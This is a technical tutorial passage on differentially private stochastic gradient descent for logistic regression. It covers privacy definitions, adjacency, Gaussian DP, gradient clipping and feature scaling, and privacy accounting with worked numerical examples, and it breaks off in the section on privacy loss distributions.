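# Differentially private stochastic gradient descent for logistic regression and other convex losses

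## Logistic regression, gradient descent and differential privacy

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a statistical model on personal records so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. At each training step, it limits how much a single record can change the model and adds random noise. DP-SGD is best known for training neural networks, but it also applies to simpler models with a convex training objective, of which logistic regression is the standard example. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so training can't get stuck at a worse one.

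Even simple convex models can leak individual records. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, give the example of the median, which minimizes the sum of distances to the data. In one dimension, some data point always attains that minimum, so publishing the median can reveal someone's record. Support vector machines, another family of convex classifiers, are often distributed in a form that contains exact data points.

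The running example is a dataset of 50,000 records, one per person, each with 20 numerical features and a yes-or-no outcome. Every feature vector has length at most 1.

### The logistic loss

Write x for a record's features and y for its outcome, coded +1 for yes and −1 for no. The model is a vector w of 20 weights. It gives a "yes" the probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)), where w·x is the weighted sum of the features. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over all records small, and the loss on one record is

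log(1 + exp(−y w·x)).

The quantity y w·x, called the margin, is positive when the model leans towards the right answer. The loss is close to zero for a large positive margin and grows roughly in a straight line as the margin turns negative. Its gradient with respect to w is

−y x · s(−y w·x), where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The factor s(−y w·x) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. So each record moves the weights along its own feature vector x, by a lot if the model gets the record wrong and by very little if the model is confidently right. The norm of a record's gradient is at most the norm of x.

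That last fact makes the loss *Lipschitz*, which means that moving the weights by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance. Here L is the length of x, so L = 1 in the running example. For a neural network, nobody knows such a bound in advance.

The loss is also *smooth*, which means that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. Its second derivative is the matrix s(m)(1 − s(m)) x xᵀ, where m is the margin. Since s(1 − s) never exceeds 1/4, the curvature in any direction is at most |x|²/4, or 1/4 in the example.

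*Strong convexity* is a positive lower bound on the curvature, and the logistic loss does not have one. One record's loss is flat in every direction perpendicular to x, and the curvature of the average loss approaches zero as the weights grow. If some choice of weights classifies every record correctly, the average loss has no minimum, because scaling those weights up always lowers it further. The usual remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds (lambda/2)|w|² to the objective. The curvature then lies between lambda and 1/4 + lambda, and the objective has exactly one minimum. The penalty's gradient, lambda·w, does not depend on the data, so it needs no privacy protection.

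### Gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small way against the average gradient: w ← w − eta · (average gradient), where eta is the learning rate. The full-batch version averages the gradients of all 50,000 records at every step. Because the loss is smooth, with curvature at most 1/4, any learning rate below 8 lowers the average loss at every full-batch step until the gradient is zero.

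Stochastic gradient descent estimates the average gradient from a small random batch. With batches of b = 500, a step takes a hundredth of the computation of a full-batch step, and a pass over the data takes 100 steps. The estimate is right on average but noisy. Ordinary training works well despite this noise, which is part of the reason to hope it will also work with deliberately added noise.

### What differential privacy guarantees

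A randomized algorithm M is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private if, for any two adjacent datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^epsilon · Pr[M(D′) in S] + delta.

The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness. The inequality does not depend on what an attacker already knows, so it holds even if the attacker has every other record.

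In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) interpret the definition as a limit on a statistical test. An attacker sees the finished model and must decide whether it was trained on D or D′. At a false alarm rate of alpha, the chance of a correct detection is at most e^epsilon · alpha + delta. With epsilon = 1, a negligible delta and a 1% false alarm rate, this limit is about 2.7%.

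Delta allows for outcomes in which the e^epsilon bound fails. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) prefer a delta smaller than 1 divided by the number of records. The running example uses delta = 0.00001, which is half of 1/50,000.

The definition protects a record, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) treats the choice of what counts as a record as central to the meaning of the guarantee. If one person contributes ten records, a guarantee for single records is much weaker for that person. The running example avoids this problem because each person contributes only one record.

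### Which datasets are adjacent

Researchers use three definitions of adjacent datasets. Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset is the other plus one record. Under replacement adjacency, often called substitution, both datasets have n records and differ in one of them. Zero-out adjacency replaces one record with a blank whose gradient is always zero, which keeps the size of the dataset fixed. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) use zero-out adjacency in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* because some ways of forming batches only make sense for a fixed n. Real training runs don't insert blanks, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes zero-out adjacency as a device of the analysis.

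The choice determines the *sensitivity*, the most that a computed quantity can change when one record changes. Suppose the trainer adds up gradients, each of length at most C. Removing a record, or zeroing it out, subtracts one gradient g and so changes the sum by at most C. Replacing the record subtracts g and adds a new gradient g′, so the sum changes by g′ − g. The length of this change can reach 2C, when both gradients have length C and point in opposite directions.

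With the logistic loss, a change close to the worst case of 2 requires different features and a model with large weights that gets both the old record and the new one badly wrong. If only the label changes and the trainer has not clipped either gradient, the record's gradient moves by exactly the length of x, which is at most 1, because s(m) + s(−m) = 1. The general proof still has to allow for the worst case.

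Under add/remove adjacency, epsilon limits how well an attacker can tell whether a person is in the data at all. Often the attacker already knows that and wants a particular fact about the person, such as the outcome y, and the relevant epsilon is then the one for replacing a record. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, warn that most software libraries compute epsilon for add/remove and therefore overstate the protection of such facts. In one of their tests, they retrained only the last layer of a pretrained image model, a task very close to logistic regression. In each repeat they trained 2,500 models, half with a target record and half with a replacement designed to be easy to tell apart from it, and measured how well an attacker could separate the two groups. The measured epsilon exceeded the add/remove figure and stayed close to the replacement figure.

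Their strongest attack inserted gradients directly, which an ordinary data contributor cannot do. Attacks that inserted a record also exceeded the add/remove figure at high sampling rates, but they weakened as the sampling rate fell, and they did not exceed it for a small network trained from scratch. The gap is therefore real, but for many training runs it will be narrower than the worst case.

For a given epsilon, a guarantee under replacement is stronger than one under add/remove, by a factor of about two according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025). In general, an (epsilon, delta) guarantee for add/remove implies a (2·epsilon, (1 + e^epsilon)·delta) guarantee for replacement.

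### Gaussian noise and the parameter mu

The Gaussian mechanism releases a sum privately by adding independent normal noise to each coordinate, with a standard deviation proportional to the sum's sensitivity. The textbook formula sets the standard deviation to the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/delta))/epsilon. It holds only for epsilon below 1, and even there it adds more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang (2018) replaced it with an exact condition in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*. At delta = 0.00001 and epsilon just under 1, the textbook formula gives a standard deviation of about 4.84 times the sensitivity, while the exact condition requires only about 3.73 times. This reduces the variance by roughly 40% for the same privacy guarantee.

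The exact condition is easiest to use through *Gaussian differential privacy*. An algorithm is mu-Gaussian differentially private, or mu-GDP, if telling apart its outputs on adjacent datasets is at least as hard as telling from one random draw whether it came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean mu, both with variance 1. A mu of zero means perfect privacy. Dong and colleagues show that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation equal to the sensitivity divided by mu gives exactly mu-GDP.

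Converting back to the older parameters loses nothing. An algorithm is mu-GDP precisely when it is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private for every epsilon ≥ 0 with

delta = Phi(−epsilon/mu + mu/2) − e^epsilon · Phi(−epsilon/mu − mu/2),

where Phi(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Take mu = 1 and try epsilon = 4.4. The first term is Phi(−3.9), about 0.0000481. The second is e^4.4 ≈ 81.5 times Phi(−4.9) ≈ 0.00000048, about 0.0000390. The difference is 0.0000091, just under the target of 0.00001. A finer search gives epsilon = 4.38, so mu = 1 means an epsilon of about 4.4 in the running example. The same calculation for other values gives:

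| mu | Error rate if the attacker balances false alarms and misses | epsilon at delta = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 31% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 16% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 7% | 16.7 |

A coin flip would have an error rate of 50%. Experts do not quite agree on which values of mu give enough privacy. Dong and colleagues call 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically non-private, while Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, consider mu = 1 reasonably good. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, try to make the choice less subjective by finding the mu at which a worst-case attack does as well as it would under a familiar epsilon with delta = 0.

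There is a good case for reporting mu alongside epsilon, or even in its place, because a single (epsilon, delta) pair leaves out most of the information about an algorithm's privacy. For example, a 1-GDP algorithm also satisfies differential privacy with epsilon = 4.38 and delta = 0.00001. If an attacker accepts a 1% false alarm rate, that pair alone implies that the detection rate could be as high as 80%, while the 1-GDP guarantee limits it to at most 9%. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) finds that for many practical algorithms mu carries almost the same information as the full set of (epsilon, delta) pairs, but it allows for exceptions that mu describes badly.

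The table also shows how the privacy guarantee depends on adjacency. Doubling the sensitivity while keeping the noise fixed doubles mu, so a sum that is 1-GDP under add/remove is 2-GDP under replacement, and epsilon rises from 4.4 to 10.0. The general conversion rule would have given an epsilon of 8.8 with a delta of 0.0008, while the exact formula at the same epsilon gives a delta of 0.00013, about a sixth of that. Pradhan and colleagues therefore recommend computing the replacement guarantee directly.

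### Many steps, one guarantee

Training uses the data many times, so the privacy losses accumulate. The basic *composition* rule for (epsilon, delta) guarantees adds the epsilons and adds the deltas, which gives a valid bound but greatly overestimates the total loss. Under Gaussian differential privacy (GDP), the squares of the parameters add instead, so steps with parameters mu₁, mu₂, … are together √(mu₁² + mu₂² + …)-GDP.

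A run of 100 noisy releases, each 0.1-GDP, is 1-GDP in total, with an epsilon of 4.4. The basic rule, with the same total delta split evenly over the steps, gives an epsilon of about 45. The square-root rule holds even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Gradient descent requires this because it computes each gradient at weights affected by earlier noise.

*Post-processing* is the other property that makes private training workable. No further calculation on a private result can weaken the guarantee, as long as it does not use the data again. The trainer can therefore scale a noisy gradient, average it with older ones or cap the size of the weights without any loss of privacy.

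### The DP-SGD update

In DP-SGD, the clipping norm C is the maximum length allowed for any one gradient, and the noise multiplier sigma is the standard deviation of the noise divided by C.

```
Input: n records, loss, penalty lambda, learning rate eta,
       clipping norm C, noise multiplier sigma,
       expected batch size b, number of steps T

w ← 0
for t = 1, ..., T:
    B ← batch that includes each record independently
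        with probability q = b/n
    for each record i in B:
        g[i] ← gradient of the loss on record i at w
        g[i] ← g[i] · min(1, C / length of g[i])      (clip)
    G ← sum of g[i] over B
        + normal noise with standard deviation sigma·C
          in every coordinate
    w ← w − eta · (G/b + lambda·w)
return w
```

Only the line that computes G releases information about the data, and everything after it is post-processing. The divisor b is the expected batch size, fixed in advance, because the number of records actually drawn would depend slightly on whether a given person is in the dataset. In the running example, C = 1 leaves every gradient unchanged, since none can be longer than 1. A smaller C permits less noise but distorts the sum.

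The full-batch case, b = n, can be worked out by hand. Let C = 1, sigma = 10 and T = 100. Under add/remove adjacency, each step has sensitivity 1 and noise of standard deviation 10, so each step is 0.1-GDP and the whole run is 1-GDP, with an epsilon of about 4.4. The noise vector has 20 coordinates and a typical length of 10·√20, or about 45. Dividing by 50,000 gives 0.0009, which is tiny compared with individual gradients of length up to 1. However, the run requires a lot of computation, with five million gradient evaluations.

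With batches of 500 and sigma = 1, the noise in the averaged gradient is about 0.009 per step, which is ten times as large as before, but training takes a hundredth of the work. Each record now enters only one batch in a hundred on average, and an attacker cannot see which. That uncertainty greatly strengthens privacy, but the square-root rule doesn't account for it, so the trainer needs a program called a privacy accountant to measure the effect.

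Papers define the noise multiplier sigma differently. Pillutla and colleagues measure it relative to the sensitivity, which is 2C because their neighboring datasets differ by replacing one record. Their sigma = 1 therefore means noise of standard deviation 2C, whereas the pseudocode above would add noise of standard deviation C.

### Where the method came from

Bassily and colleagues credit Williams and McSherry with the first study of gradient descent with noisy updates, and that study's approach to logistic regression inspired their own. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2013) moved to stochastic gradient descent on small batches that do not overlap. Bassily and colleagues saw that picking records at random, without this restriction, gives far better privacy for the same settings. Their algorithm uses one random record per step and takes n² steps, which would be 2.5 billion in the running example.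 They designed it to prove how small the error could be in principle, and they did not need to clip gradients because they assumed a Lipschitz loss.

Abadi and colleagues brought the method to neural networks in 2016. They clipped each gradient because no bound was available, grouped records into batches, and invented a tighter way to add up the privacy loss. They added noise to the training steps rather than the finished model because nobody has a useful bound on how much a neural network's final weights depend on one record, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. That reasoning is weaker for logistic regression with an L2 penalty, because strong convexity bounds how far one record can move the minimum. Adding noise once, at the end, is then a serious alternative to DP-SGD.

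## Bounding the influence of each record: feature scaling and gradient clipping

A trainer can bound each record's influence by scaling the features before training or by clipping the gradients during training. For logistic regression, scaling is usually enough. A record's gradient is never longer than its feature vector, so if every feature vector has length at most 1, clipping at C = 1 has no effect on the gradients.

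### Scaling the features

The safest scaling uses only public knowledge. Suppose the trainer knows a plausible range for each of the 20 features, such as 0 to 120 for age. The trainer can map each range to the interval from −1 to 1 and clip values outside it. Every feature vector then has length at most √20, so dividing by √20 reduces the maximum length to 1. The trainer can also shorten individual vectors by replacing any x longer than 1 with x/|x|. Both operations scale each record independently of the others.

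Dividing every feature vector by the length of the longest one in the dataset lets a single record change the gradients of all the others. Suppose one record has length 40 and the other 49,999 have length 10. Scaling shrinks the others to length 0.25 if the long record is present and to length 1 if it is removed. At w = 0, each gradient is half as long as its scaled feature vector. If the 49,999 gradients all point the same way, removing the long record increases the length of their sum from about 6,250 to about 25,000, but the trainer has added only enough noise to hide a change of 1.

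Standardizing features with the data's own means and standard deviations causes a milder version of this leak. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) gives a framework for bounding the extra privacy loss by how much one record can change the preprocessing. With a large dataset, this is unnecessary because private preprocessing uses so little of the privacy budget. If the whole run must be 1-GDP and preprocessing uses mu = 0.2, that leaves mu = √(1 − 0.04), or about 0.98, for training. With that 0.2, the trainer can release the sum of the 50,000 feature vectors with noise of standard deviation 5 in each coordinate, so the error in each mean is only about 0.0001.

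*The importance of feature preprocessing for differentially private linear optimization* (2023) subtracts a differentially private estimate of the mean from the features before running DP-SGD. Its error bound grows with the diameter of the data, the largest distance between two feature vectors. Shifting therefore helps when the records form a tight cluster far from the origin. Most of each vector's length then comes from an offset shared by all records, which uses up the permitted length without helping to predict the outcome. Shifted vectors can have length up to 2, so the trainer has to enforce the length bound again.

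The scale of individual features also matters, because DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every coordinate, while a feature that barely varies produces only small differences between gradients. *Duet* (2019) warns that noise can be especially harmful to such features, and describes how to standardize each feature privately using a noisy mean and scale. This still requires initial bounds on the values. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) obtained them from a language model that received only public descriptions of the features. The paper classes bounds taken from the data's own minima and maxima as not fully private.

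An intercept is easier to overlook. Software often implements it as an extra feature equal to 1 for every record, which turns a feature vector of length 1 into one of length √2. If the trainer neither clips gradients nor increases the noise, a run that should be 1-GDP is only 1.41-GDP, and epsilon is about 6.6 instead of 4.4. Dividing the extended vector by √2 restores the bound. Setting the extra feature to 0.5 instead of 1 also helps by reducing the maximum length to 1.12, but the intercept's weight must then be twice as large. The running example has no separate intercept column, so its bound stays at 1. The clipping line is still worth keeping in the code because it protects the guarantee against scaling mistakes.

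### The loss that clipping implies

A logistic gradient always points along x or directly against it, depending on the label. Clipping therefore only caps its size, and the clipped gradient is

−y x · min(s(−m), C/|x|),

where m = y w·x is the margin. For C below |x|, the cap takes effect when the margin is below

m₀ = ln(|x|/C − 1).

If |x| = 1 and the clipping threshold is C = 0.25, the trainer clips the gradient of every record whose margin is below m₀ = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, which means every record whose correct label has a predicted probability below 75%. At w = 0, all margins are zero and all gradients have length 0.5, so clipping halves them all. With C = 0.5, m₀ is zero and clipping affects only records the model misclassifies.

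This capped gradient is itself the gradient of a convex loss. As a function of the margin, the logistic loss has slope −s(−m), which rises steadily from −1 to 0. Capping replaces every slope steeper than −C/|x| with exactly −C/|x|. The slope still never decreases as the margin grows, which is what convexity means for a function of one variable. Integrating it gives the clipped loss:

- log(1 + exp(−m)) for m ≥ m₀
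- log(1 + exp(−m₀)) + (C/|x|)(m₀ − m) for m < m₀

So the clipped loss is logistic above m₀ and linear below it. With C = 0.25, a record with a margin of −4 has a clipped loss of about 1.6, compared with an ordinary logistic loss of 4.0.

*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for every convex loss that depends on the weights only through w·x, DP-SGD with clipping is equivalent to DP-SGD on a different convex loss with Lipschitz constant C. The paper compares this clipped loss to the Huber loss from robust statistics, which replaces the steep parts of the squared error with straight lines. The usual convergence guarantees apply, but to the minimum of the clipped loss rather than the original loss. Privacy proofs for releasing only the final model also rely on the clipped loss being convex.

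For other convex losses, the clipped gradient may not be the gradient of any function. Wherever clipping takes effect, the clipped gradient has length C, and it can be the gradient of a function only if the original gradient had constant length along each contour of the loss. The logistic loss on one record meets this condition because the loss and the length of its gradient both depend only on the margin. Song and colleagues prove that softmax regression, the extension to three or more classes, does not meet it, and that clipping each class's part of the gradient separately doesn't fix the problem. Clipped softmax regression may still find good weights in practice, but the theory for convex losses no longer applies to it.

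An L2 penalty causes the same difficulty if the trainer includes it in each record's loss before clipping. The DP-SGD pseudocode avoids this by adding the penalty's gradient, lambda·w, after clipping.

### How clipping moves the optimum

At the minimum of the average loss, the records' gradients sum to zero. Clipping shortens only the long gradients, so a few long ones may no longer cancel out many short ones.

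Song and colleagues give an example with a single feature. Two thirds of the records have x = 0.5 and the outcome "yes", and the remaining third have x = 1 and the outcome "no". Without clipping, the best weight is 0, where two gradients of length 0.25 balance each gradient of length 0.5. Clipping at C = 0.25 halves the longer gradients and leaves the others unchanged. This moves the optimum to 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, where the model gives the records with x = 1 a 90% probability of "yes". The average loss rises from 0.69 to 0.96.

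More data does not remove this error. Song and colleagues prove that for any C below 1/4 and any sufficiently large dataset size, there is a dataset on which the loss stays above its minimum by an amount proportional to log(1/C).

Clipping also distorts predictions when all feature vectors are equally long. Consider a group of records with the same feature vector, of length 1, and suppose that the model can fit this group independently of the others. A share p of them, more than half, have the outcome "yes". Ordinary logistic regression predicts p. If C is below p, clipping weakens the pull of the "no" records, and the gradients cancel when the predicted probability is

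1 − C(1 − p)/p.

| C | Prediction if 60% are "yes" | Extra average loss | Prediction if 90% are "yes" | Extra average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 0 | 92% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.010 | 94% | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 83% | 0.153 | 97% | 0.059 |

Clipping therefore makes the model overconfident. In this simple setting, the predictions stay on the correct side of 50%, so a trainer who needs only labels can use a smaller C than one who needs accurate probabilities.

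### Convergence with clipped and noisy gradients

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked out how large the bias can be in general. They first considered clipping the full average gradient once per step. This doesn't change the gradient's direction, so gradient descent still reaches the minimum, and clipping only slows the early steps.

Clipping the gradients of randomly drawn records introduces a bias that can keep the algorithm from reaching the minimum. Let v be the standard deviation of these gradients around their mean, and let C be the clipping threshold. Koloskova and colleagues prove that the algorithm can reduce the size of the average loss's gradient to about min(v, v²/C), and that for some functions it cannot do better by more than a constant factor. The same limit applies to DP-SGD. Larger batches reduce the sampling noise but not the bias,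 because DP-SGD clips each record's gradient before averaging. In a test of logistic regression with one record per step and no privacy noise, lowering the learning rate brought the gradient closer to zero without clipping, but no longer did so with clipping.

These are worst cases over all functions with a given v, and they don't apply to the running example with C = 1, where nothing is clipped. Later work gives other conditions under which the bias disappears. In *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping*, Mukherjee and Liu (2026) prove that clipped, noisy SGD converges with probability 1 if the learning rate decays suitably and C exceeds the greatest possible distance between a record's gradient and the average gradient. This result adds little for logistic regression with scaled features, because C = 1 already avoids all clipping.

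Mukherjee and Liu also keep the noise per step fixed while the number of steps goes to infinity, so the total privacy loss grows without bound. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) stresses the difference between such convergence results and those where the trainer sets the noise to meet a fixed (epsilon, delta) over the whole run. With a fixed total budget, the error bound typically does not shrink to zero as the number of steps grows.

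*Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (Lobanov and Koloskova, 2026) shows that the bias vanishes when the model can fit every record exactly and the batches are large enough. A logistic regression with 20 features will rarely fit 50,000 records exactly. The paper's algorithm also clips the batch average instead of each record's gradient, which is a poor fit for privacy because one record could reverse the clipped average and change it by as much as 2C. If the trainer clips each record's gradient before averaging, adding or removing a record changes a 500-record average by at most C/500.

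Two analyses include the trade-off between bias and privacy noise. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2025) studies convex losses with a fixed clipping threshold C and finds that the error settles at a level that depends on both the bias and the noise. In its bounds, the best C rises or stays the same as epsilon increases, and falls or stays the same as the number of features increases. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) separates the same two sources of error and adds that, if gradients vary more in some directions than in others, the bias depends on how the trainer measures a gradient's length.

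### Choosing the clipping norm

The choice of C does not affect epsilon, because the noise has standard deviation sigma·C and so scales with the sensitivity. Halving C halves the noise, but once C is smaller than every gradient's norm, it also halves each record's contribution, and the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. *Automatic Clipping* (2022) reports this for GPT-2 language models, where clipping shortened every record's gradient in every iteration and so gave them all the same length. A logistic regression with a very small C similarly adds up the directions of the "yes" vectors and subtracts those of the "no" vectors, almost regardless of how well the model already fits them.

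How much bias is worth accepting depends on the size of the dataset. The bias does not shrink as n grows, but the cost of the noise does. A standard bound that Song and colleagues quote puts the extra average loss due to noise at roughly

C · R · √(d ln(1/delta)) / (epsilon · n),

where R is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. For the running example with epsilon = 1 and R = 5, this is about 0.0015 at C = 1. Choosing C = 0.5 would save less than 0.001, while the table above shows clipping losses of 0.010 and 0.015 at that C. So C = 1 is the better choice here. The bound leaves out constant factors, but it suggests that halving C would only start to pay off with a few thousand records, or with many more features.

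*Adaptive clipping* changes C during training. The usual method estimates the share of gradients shorter than C and adjusts C to bring that share to a target, such as one half. *ICML 2026 Spotlight*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), describes two drawbacks of this method. Estimating the share uses private data, so it requires more privacy budget or more noise. Late in training, when many gradients are small, the fixed target can also keep pushing C down.

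The second drawback is serious for logistic regression, because the model becomes confident about most records and their gradients shrink. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1 on the median record, and feature vectors have length 1, a target quantile of one half lowers C to about 0.1. A group with 60% "yes" outcomes then gets a predicted "yes" probability of 93%. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) proves that clipping at a quantile of the gradient lengths causes a bias similar to that from a fixed C, though a careful schedule for the quantile and the learning rate can reduce it.

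Newer methods avoid the extra privacy loss. SlaClip, which 机器之心 reports on, adds coordinates to each gradient that record how far its length falls below C, while keeping the extended gradient within length C. The noisy sum then also contains a rough distribution of the gradient lengths. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) adjusts C using only the current weights, which adds no privacy loss because it is post-processing. However, the method uses the spectrum of a neural network's weight matrix, and binary logistic regression has only a weight vector. With scaled features, there is little reason to adapt C anyway, because the maximum gradient length is known from the start.

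### Features without a natural bound

Some features, such as incomes or transaction counts, have no obvious maximum, so the analyst has to choose a bound. A loose bound makes the noise large compared with a typical record, while a tight one distorts the data. *Differentially Private Truncation of Unbounded Data via Public Second Moments* (Cao, Bi and Zhang, 2026) makes this choice easier by using a small public dataset, or just its second-moment matrix (the average of x xᵀ). The method multiplies each private feature vector by the inverse square root of that matrix, which gives the features roughly equal spread in every direction. It then shortens any vector longer than about √(d(1 + ln n)), which depends only on the number of features, d, and the number of records, n.

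For a dataset the size of the running example, the radius is about 15, which is cautious because a typical transformed vector has length √20, or about 4.5. If the features were normally distributed, fewer than one vector in a thousand would be longer than 6.8, so a radius of 7 would more than halve the noise and alter very few records. Features with more extreme values would need a larger radius.

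Cao and colleagues report better accuracy and stability than methods that use only private data, on both synthetic and real datasets. They train logistic regression with a private version of Newton's method rather than DP-SGD, but the scaling happens before training, so it works with either. It would also help DP-SGD handle features that barely vary. A poor match between the public and private data would reduce accuracy but not privacy, because the trainer still enforces the radius on every private record. Public second moments are therefore a good option when they come from a similar population. Without them, a reasonable fallback is to use public ranges for each feature, followed by a private mean and scale.

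## Computing the privacy loss when batches are sampled independently

With scaled features and C = 1, one record can change a batch's gradient sum by at most 1. This section calculates how much an attacker could learn from a whole run of such sums, each computed on a random part of the data with noise added. The DP-SGD pseudocode includes each record in a batch independently, which is called *Poisson subsampling*. The running example uses q = 0.01, so b = 500 on average, and takes T = 1,000 steps, or ten passes over the data, with sigma = 1. The calculations below assume the attacker sees all 1,000 noisy sums, even though most trainers release only the final model.

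### Why a random batch protects a record

Suppose the attacker knows every record but one and wants to find out whether that one is in the dataset. In the worst case, its gradient has length 1 at every step and the attacker knows the direction. Only the part of the noisy sum along this direction is then informative. Call it y, after subtracting what the other records contributed. If the record is not in the dataset, y has the normal distribution N(0, sigma²). If it is in the dataset, the batch may still have missed it, so y has a mixture distribution:

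(1 − q)·N(0, sigma²) + q·N(1, sigma²).

A real attacker could not do the subtraction exactly, because the other records also join the batch at random. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, treat this extra randomness as post-processing, which cannot weaken the guarantee.

The attacker's evidence from one step is the likelihood ratio of the two distributions:

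1 − q + q·exp((2y − 1)/(2·sigma²)).

With q = 0.01 and sigma = 1, an output of y = 3 gives a ratio of 1.11, which is weak evidence that the record is present. If every batch contained the record, the same output would give a ratio of 12.2. The ratio never falls below 0.99, so no single step can give much evidence that the record is absent. But the ratio has no upper limit, and a rare output such as y = 7 gives a ratio of 7.6.

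Over the run, the record is in about ten batches. If the attacker knew which ten, the run would be √10-GDP, with an epsilon of about 18. Keeping the batches secret brings epsilon below 2, as calculated below. Most of the protection would therefore be lost if the attacker obtained a log of which records were in which batch.

The worst case is pessimistic for logistic regression, where only badly misclassified records have gradients close to length 1. If a record's gradient had length 0.5 at every step, its privacy loss would be the same as with sigma = 2, but the guarantee has to hold for every possible record.

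Poisson subsampling draws each batch independently, so a *privacy accountant* can analyze one step and then combine 1,000 such steps. According to Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, this convenience is largely why Poisson subsampling became the default in private machine learning. Accountants differ in how much information they keep about each step.

### Strong composition

The simplest approach describes each step by a single (epsilon, delta) pair. Sampling turns an (epsilon, delta) guarantee into one with

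epsilon₀ = ln(1 + q(e^epsilon − 1)) and delta₀ = q·delta.

When epsilon is small, this is close to multiplying both numbers by q. The strong composition theorem, which Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, call advanced composition, then bounds the total epsilon for T steps by

epsilon₀·√(2T·ln(1/delta′)) + T·epsilon₀·(e^epsilon₀ − 1),

at a total delta of T·delta₀ + delta′. For small epsilon₀ the first term dominates, so the total grows with the square root of T.

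In the running example, epsilon₀ is not small. If half of the total delta goes to the individual steps, a step without sampling has an epsilon of about 5.0. Sampling lowers this to 0.92, and the theorem then gives a total of about 1,500, which is too large to be useful. Just adding up the epsilons would give 920. The theorem's total is so large because it includes a loss of 0.92 for each of the 1,000 steps, although the loss is that high only for very rare outputs.

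Strong composition does better with more noise, but its bound is still loose. Abadi and colleagues compared it with their own accountant at q = 0.01 and sigma = 4, with the same delta as in the running example. After 100 passes over the data, strong composition gave an epsilon of 9.34, while their accountant gave 1.26.

### The moments accountant and Rényi differential privacy

That accountant, called the *moments accountant*, keeps track of averages of powers of the likelihood ratio, so rare outputs count only in proportion to their probability. Researchers now treat it as part of Rényi differential privacy (RDP). For a chosen order alpha > 1, the Rényi divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

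D = ln(A)/(alpha − 1), where A is the average of (P/Q)^alpha under Q.

The divergences of the steps add up because the likelihood ratio for the whole run is the product of the ratios for the steps.

For Gaussian mixtures and whole-number orders, *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (2025) gives a formula that avoids integration. With the mixture above as P and N(0, sigma²) as Q, it becomes

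A = sum over k from 0 to alpha of (alpha choose k)·(1 − q)^(alpha − k)·q^k·exp(k(k − 1)/(2·sigma²)).

Markov's inequality converts the total divergence into a guarantee with epsilon = D + ln(1/delta)/(alpha − 1). The accountant tries many orders and keeps the best result. For the running example, three of them give:

| alpha | Total Rényi divergence | epsilon at delta = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | 2.63 |
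| 8 | 0.89 | 2.54 |
| 9 | 1.78 | 3.22 |

Higher orders are no use here. At alpha = 10 the total divergence jumps to 38, because the last term of the sum, q¹⁰·e⁴⁵, is about 0.35, compared with 0.004 for the last term at alpha = 9. With so little noise, the high powers depend almost entirely on outputs that practically never occur.

A sharper conversion,

epsilon = D + ln((alpha − 1)/alpha) − (ln(delta) + ln(alpha))/(alpha − 1),

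lowers the best result to about 2.1. Some slack remains whatever the conversion. As Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, explains, Rényi divergences do not determine the exact (epsilon, delta) guarantee, so every conversion from them loses something. On the other hand, the calculation is quick, and it takes no longer for a million steps than for one.

### Privacy loss distributions

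The remedy is to keep the whole distribution. The privacy loss L is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and its distribution when the output comes from P is the *privacy loss distribution* (PLD). The exact delta for any epsilon is the average of

max(0, 1 − e^(epsilon − L)).

The total privacy loss over 1,000 steps is the sum of 1,000 independent draws from the one-step distribution. Its distribution is therefore the 1,000-fold convolution of the one-step distribution, which the fast Fourier transform computes efficiently.

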